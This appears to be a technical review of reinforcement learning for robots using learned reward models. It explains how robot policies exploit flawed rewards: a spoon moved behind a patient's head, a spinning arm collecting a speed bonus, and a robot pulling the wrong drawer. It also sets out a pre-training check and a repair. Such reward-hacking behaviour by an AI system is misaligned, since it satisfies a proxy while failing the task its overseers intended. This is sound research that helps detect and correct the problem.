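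The survival instinct can't explain why RL-SaLLM-F succeeded with a less faithful reward, because its robot trained online rather than on recorded data. Tu and colleagues' first attempt also serves as a rough control, since it used labels only slightly better than chance and failed.

A robot training online can also learn the task from early endings. If a fall ends the attempt, a constant reward of 1 per step is enough to teach a robot to stay upright. Shin and colleagues cite earlier work that found a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough to do well on standard benchmarks.

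### Fine-tuning a pretrained policy

A pretrained policy can explore, but it starts with good behaviour, and many fine-tuning methods penalise it for moving far from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty is

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. A constant reward multiplies every attempt by the same factor and changes nothing. The starting policy is therefore the natural baseline, and a shuffled reward shows whether the training procedure improves the policy without any help from the reward.

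Wrong rewards sometimes improve language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised one mathematics model's accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the training algorithm amplified the model's existing behaviors, whether the model had already been trained on the test problems, or whether strong models tolerate random rewards better. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of one model were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards and got different results, so the starting policy matters as well as the data. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that random rewards can also do serious harm when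 a model is trained on a broad range of prompts.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained robot policy to open a particular drawer, using either Robometer's score or the simulator's own completion signal as the reward. The policy's success rate started at 17.2% and rose by 10.2 percentage points with Robometer and by 13.9 with the completion signal. The completion signal shows what a correct reward can achieve with the same training, but only a run with an uninformative reward can show how much of the 10.2-point gain the training would have produced anyway.

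The robots' mistakes are separate evidence that the choice of reward mattered. The share of attempts that failed because the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points with Robometer and by 1.6 points with the completion signal. The starting policy, training method and number of attempts were the same, so the extra mistakes came from the reward.

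## How an unfaithful reward trains a bad policy

After training on Robometer's score, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often. It also opened the right drawer more often, so its rising success rate did not reveal the problem. Here the flawed reward made an existing mistake more common. A flawed reward can also lead the policy to behaviour that was missing from the data used to test the reward, and the policy may then fail almost every time.

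### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien and colleagues gave the name "reward misidentification" to a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but trains a poor policy. They were the first to study it systematically. Besides the feeding task, they used Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target, and Itch Scratching, in which a robot must scratch a spot on a patient's arm.

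To rule out a shortage of data as the cause, the researchers collected 324 attempts of widely varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A scripted teacher compared every pair, producing 52,326 labels. The researchers fitted a reward network to these labels and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts. They then froze the network and trained a policy on it for a million steps.

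| Task | Accuracy on test pairs (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with predefined reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

A policy can also be bad because the learning algorithm failed to find behaviour that scores highly under the reward. To check for this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with the learned reward. The unsuccessful policy scored higher on all three tasks (45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher), so the failures came from the learned reward rather than the learning algorithm.

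On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the same check showed that the learning algorithm had failed, rather than the reward. With 52,326 labels, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the predefined reward. But the learned reward scored the better policy higher, at 816 against 191. Tien and colleagues attribute this exception to HalfCheetah's simple predefined reward, since the reward network receives the robot's forward speed as an input.

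More labels helped on some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 labels to 60% with the full set, but success at Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. Each figure is an average over only three seeds. Tien and colleagues also chose tasks that show the problem, so their results demonstrate how badly an accurate reward can fail but are weak evidence of how often it does.

### The spoon behind the head

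On the feeding task, the learned reward got the sign of the distance penalty wrong once the spoon passed the patient's mouth. Let y be the spoon's position in centimetres along a front-to-back line through the patient's head, with the mouth at 0 and negative values in front of it. The predefined reward includes a penalty for distance, −|y|. Nearly all the recorded attempts approach from the front, where −|y| equals y, so a network that simply rewards a larger y ranks them correctly. Five centimetres past the mouth, however, the correct value is −5 and the network's is +5. The robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

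On Reacher, the learned reward was thrown off by inputs that have no effect on the predefined reward, such as joint speed. Tien and colleagues call these distractor features. In the recorded attempts, faster states had slightly higher rewards, so the network learned to give a little extra for speed. This did almost no harm on the test pairs, but a policy can spin the arm so fast that the small bonus adds up to more than the reward for reaching the target. The trained arm folded up and spun, even though the same network had correctly ranked attempts in which the arm only folded up below attempts that reached the target.

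Removing the distractors drastically improved the Reacher policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. Removing them did not help with feeding, because the reward for that task should depend on the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

Removing an input that does matter is far worse. When the feeding reward network could not observe the pieces of food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth and spill its contents, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts. When the network had all the relevant inputs, the robot succeeded in 97%. The policy did not need to observe the food as long as its reward took the food into account. A policy trained on the predefined reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without that input.

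In Itch Scratching, the tool must touch the right spot, move far enough from its last point of contact and not press too hard. The network had all the measurements needed to detect this combination, but neither more labels nor a larger network produced a robot that could scratch. Adding one input that indicates whether a scratch has just occurred greatly improved performance.

### Why the test data did not reveal the problem

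Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between learned and predefined rewards both on the kind of data used to fit the reward and on the states the policy reached during training. For feeding, they compared a reward learned from error-free labels with one learned from noisy labels, given by a teacher who sometimes chose the worse attempt. The noisy-label reward was closer to the predefined one on the fitting data (0.136 against 0.165) but farther from it on the policy's states (0.164 against 0.130). Similarly, a larger reward network was closer than a smaller one on the fitting data (0.210 against 0.233) but farther on the policy's states (0.707 against 0.598).

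*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Luo and colleagues cite the paper for the same point about prediction error.

For example, suppose the spoon is behind the head in one recorded step out of 1,000, and the learned reward is wrong by 10 there and exact everywhere else. The average error over the recorded steps is only 0.01, but a policy that keeps the spoon behind the head receives a reward that is wrong by 10 at every step.

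The calculation also shows that, in principle, a small enough average error would rule this out if the data covered every possible state and action. If each made up at least 1% of the data, for example, an average error of 0.01 would mean an error of at most 1 in any of them, and limiting the error everywhere also limits the regret. But the accuracy required depends on the rarest behaviour the policy could adopt, and a robot arm can move in far more ways than any set of recordings covers evenly.

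(The missing data need not be rare by nature. Tien and colleagues' hidden-food reward was already far from the predefined one on the fitting data, with an EPIC distance of 0.684 against 0.165 for the fully informed reward, so a test could have caught that failure before any robot trained on it.)

Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the policy for straying from the data used to fit the reward. They trained a second network to distinguish that data from the policy's behaviour, and reduced the reward by a penalty based on the network's output. They tried four penalty strengths, and performance got worse. The policy apparently exploited errors in the second network too, which gave it another way to earn reward without doing the task.

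Tien and colleagues also collected labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old attempts, and updated both networks. The reward still predicted preferences well, but the policy still performed poorly. They call this test preliminary, and its result conflicts with the success of PEBBLE and similar methods, which rely on new labels to correct such errors. The starting point may explain the difference, since PEBBLE begins with exploration and an untrained reward network, while this procedure began with a network that had already learned the wrong rule. No experiment has tested that explanation.

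### The wrong drawer

Fine-tuning avoids some of these dangers by keeping a pretrained policy near its starting behaviour. In their drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues took a policy trained on demonstrations, fine-tuned it over 5,040 attempts with a single reward at the end of each, and tested it on 512 more.

An attempt counted as a success if the policy opened the middle drawer at least 54 mm. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the policy did not do this and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

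| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The 1.6-point increase under the completion signal is within the margin of error. All five training runs with Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures, and so did three more that Luo and colleagues ran on another machine.

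An ordinary test, which compares successes with all failures together, would have shown little wrong with Robometer. Luo and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well its scores separate successes from failures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, it was 0.850 for successes against all failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures.

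The first figure hides the second because most failures were of another kind. Of 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer. In the other 352 the robot usually achieved very little, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the average weighted by these numbers:

(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 = 0.850.

To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues rescored a larger set of recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every kind of attempt scored close to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). Robometer evidently detects that a drawer has been opened but does not distinguish whether it is the one named in the instruction.

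The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies pulled the wrong drawer more often than any of the three policies trained on completion.

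### How training multiplies a mistake

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for fine-tuning under a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. The formula multiplies the starting policy's probability of each attempt by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results, so a small β means strong optimization pressure.

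An invented example with the drawer policy's starting shares shows what this does. Say that every success scores 0.60, every wrong-drawer failure 0.55 and every other failure 0.20. At β = 0.5 the three multipliers are

- exp(0.60 / 0.5) = 3.32 for successes
- exp(0.55 / 0.5) = 3.00 for wrong-drawer failures
- exp(0.20 / 0.5) = 1.49 for other failures.

Multiplying the starting shares of 17.2%, 14.1% and 68.7% by these numbers gives 57.1, 42.4 and 102.5, which add up to 202. After rescaling, successes make up 28% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures 21%. Both shares have grown and the share of other failures has shrunk, even though the reward correctly ranks successes highest.

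The next table continues the example with stronger pressure. In the last two columns, only the score for wrong-drawer failures changes, from 0.55 to 0.65, which ranks these failures above successes.

| β | Successes (%), wrong drawer at 0.55 | Wrong drawer (%) | Successes (%), wrong drawer at 0.65 | Wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 21 | 27 | 24 |
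| 0.1 | 64 | 32 | 41 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 94 | 6 | 9 | 91 |

An outcome becomes more frequent as long as its score is above the policy's current average. The average starts at 0.32, so wrong-drawer failures, which score 0.55, become more frequent at first. As the other failures disappear, the average rises, and it reaches 0.55 at a β of about 0.12. After that, only successes score above average, and wrong-drawer failures become less frequent.

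If wrong-drawer failures score 0.65, moderate optimization pressure still raises the success rate from 17% to 41%, but stronger pressure makes it collapse. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would see it improve steadily until the collapse began.

Robometer's real scores were close to those in the first version of the example, averaging 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts. Luo and colleagues used the formula to reweight the starting policy's 512 recorded attempts, choosing β to match the increase in reward from training. The reweighting predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. Over all eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2 points.

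The collapse also occurred in another set-up, where Luo and colleagues froze a different drawer policy and trained only its choice among 24 fixed sequences of random input. Robometer scored this policy's wrong-drawer failures above its successes. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The formula describes fine-tuning only approximately. It redistributes probability among outcomes the policy already produces, whereas real training also creates new behaviour. An outcome with zero probability stays at zero however high its score, so the formula could not have predicted the spoon behind the head from attempts that all stayed in front of the face. In some of the other drawer studies, the predicted changes were also nearly twice the measured ones, or more.

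### Which outcomes compete

The example assumes that training can turn any other attempt into a wrong-drawer failure. Suppose instead that training can only shift attempts between the right drawer and the wrong one, leaving the other failures unchanged. Wrong-drawer failures start at 45% of those two outcomes combined. With the original scores of 0.60 and 0.55, that share falls to 43% at β = 0.5, 33% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.02. The reward has the same error as before, but wrong-drawer failures now become rarer at every level of pressure.

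Luo and colleagues tested this on a stacking task. A robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked. The policy therefore produced both correct and wrong stacks, and the result of training depended on how their scores compared.

When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted its effect for three arrangements.

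| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy in the second position, nearly red | Increase | 20 | 69 |
| Target in the second position, decoy nearly red | No increase | 18 | 0 |
| Decoy in the second position, nearly red or blue | No increase | 18 | 0 |

In the third arrangement, training included attempts with decoys of both colours. The policy chooses the same position whichever colour the decoy is, and Robometer scored blue stacks so low that the combined scores favoured the target's position.

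In the second arrangement, which is the most informative, wrong stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the overall average of 0.34. Under the rule that worked for the drawers, wrong stacks should have become more common, but they disappeared because correct stacks scored even higher, at 0.73.

This flexibility also weakens the explanation. Someone has to decide which outcomes compete, and if they decide after training, they could explain almost any result. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the cubes to see how the starting policy chose, and by fixing their predictions in advance. An engineer with a less predictable policy may not know which outcomes compete.

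Competition also explains why a more accurate reward can make a mistake spread faster. If the reward in the drawer example scored ordinary failures at 0.10 instead of 0.20, it would separate them more widely from successes. But at β = 0.5, wrong-drawer failures would then grow to 23% instead of 21%, because the ordinary failures they replace would score lower.

### Checking and repairing a reward before training

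An engineer can use this prediction to test the reward, because it needs only the starting policy's attempts. The engineer runs the policy, labels each attempt by outcome, scores the attempts with the reward, and checks whether any kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it competes with. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, this took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training.

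Evidence for the check comes from only nine studies on two tasks, and it covers only failures that someone has thought to label and the starting policy already makes. The check would still have caught the drawer problem on the physical robot, where Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's trials.

Training more gently does not solve the problem when a reward fails the check. In a study that started from another drawer policy, the first quarter of training raised successes by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7. By the end of training, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8. Stopping at the quarter mark would have avoided most of the added failures but also lost most of the added successes.

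Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by changing the images it is computed from. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. A robot that pulled the upper drawer gets no credit for it, because the drawer doesn't appear to move in the new frames.

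The average score of wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while scores for successes fell very little. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, nearly the same as training on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, training on the repaired reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained on the repaired reward pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

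Two controls show that the repair depends on resetting the objects and on doing so selectively. Rendering the frames a second time without the reset did not fix the problem. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts, because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair requires a simulator during training, though the resulting policy can run on a real robot. It also requires a task in which the robot never needs to move an unnamed object, which would exclude tasks such as clearing a path to the named object.

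### Selecting, filtering and training

According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, the harder a reward is optimized, the more closely it must match the true task reward. A reward used to select or filter finished attempts only needs to rank them roughly correctly, while one used for training at every step needs the closest match. A reward used to monitor a robot must reflect a failure as it happens.

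Results on the RRM-Bench-1K benchmark support the claim about filtering. For each of Robometer, RoboReward and GPT-6.1 Sol, the highest-scoring tenth of attempts contained about twice the usual share of fully completed ones. RoboReward achieved this even though its scores hardly drop when a robot undoes its own progress, which would make it nearly useless as a monitor. Monitoring also fails when the camera view omits the relevant part of the scene. Many of the evaluators still reported progress from such views, and none had a way to report that the evidence was missing.

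However, selection can optimize the reward more strongly than it seems to, because the more candidates there are, the more the result depends on which behavior gets the highest score. In the drawer example with the original scores, the best of four attempts is a success 53% of the time and a wrong-drawer failure 25% of the time. With 16 attempts, those figures are 95% and 5%. But if wrong-drawer failures score 0.65, the best of 16 is a wrong-drawer failure 91% of the time, about the same as after training at β = 0.02.

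When Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts from one of their drawer studies by Robometer's score, 13 of the top 16 were wrong-drawer failures. Keeping only the few highest-scored attempts from such a collection would therefore yield mostly failures, although the top tenth would still contain a useful mixture of successes and failures. Liang and colleagues mention a similar problem in selecting single actions, where a poorly matched scoring model reduced a robot policy's simulated success rate to under a fifth on deliberately difficult instructions.

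Stronger pressure makes some reward errors more harmful and others less. Suppose the reward in the example overrates ordinary failures, scoring them 0.40 instead of 0.20. At β = 0.5, this error slows learning, and successes reach 23% instead of 28%. At β = 0.02, it makes no visible difference, because ordinary failures disappear either way. Overrating wrong-drawer failures by 0.10, however, lowers success by one percentage point at β = 0.5 and by 85 points at β = 0.02.

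The corridor with a bonus is a small example of this. Its reward was correct on five of the seven moves, but the highest-scoring policy made only the other two. For a policy that trains from scratch with no penalty for change, the reward's average error over ordinary attempts therefore mostly reflects errors that will soon stop mattering. The errors that continue to matter are in the highest-scoring attempts, including ones the policy has not yet made.
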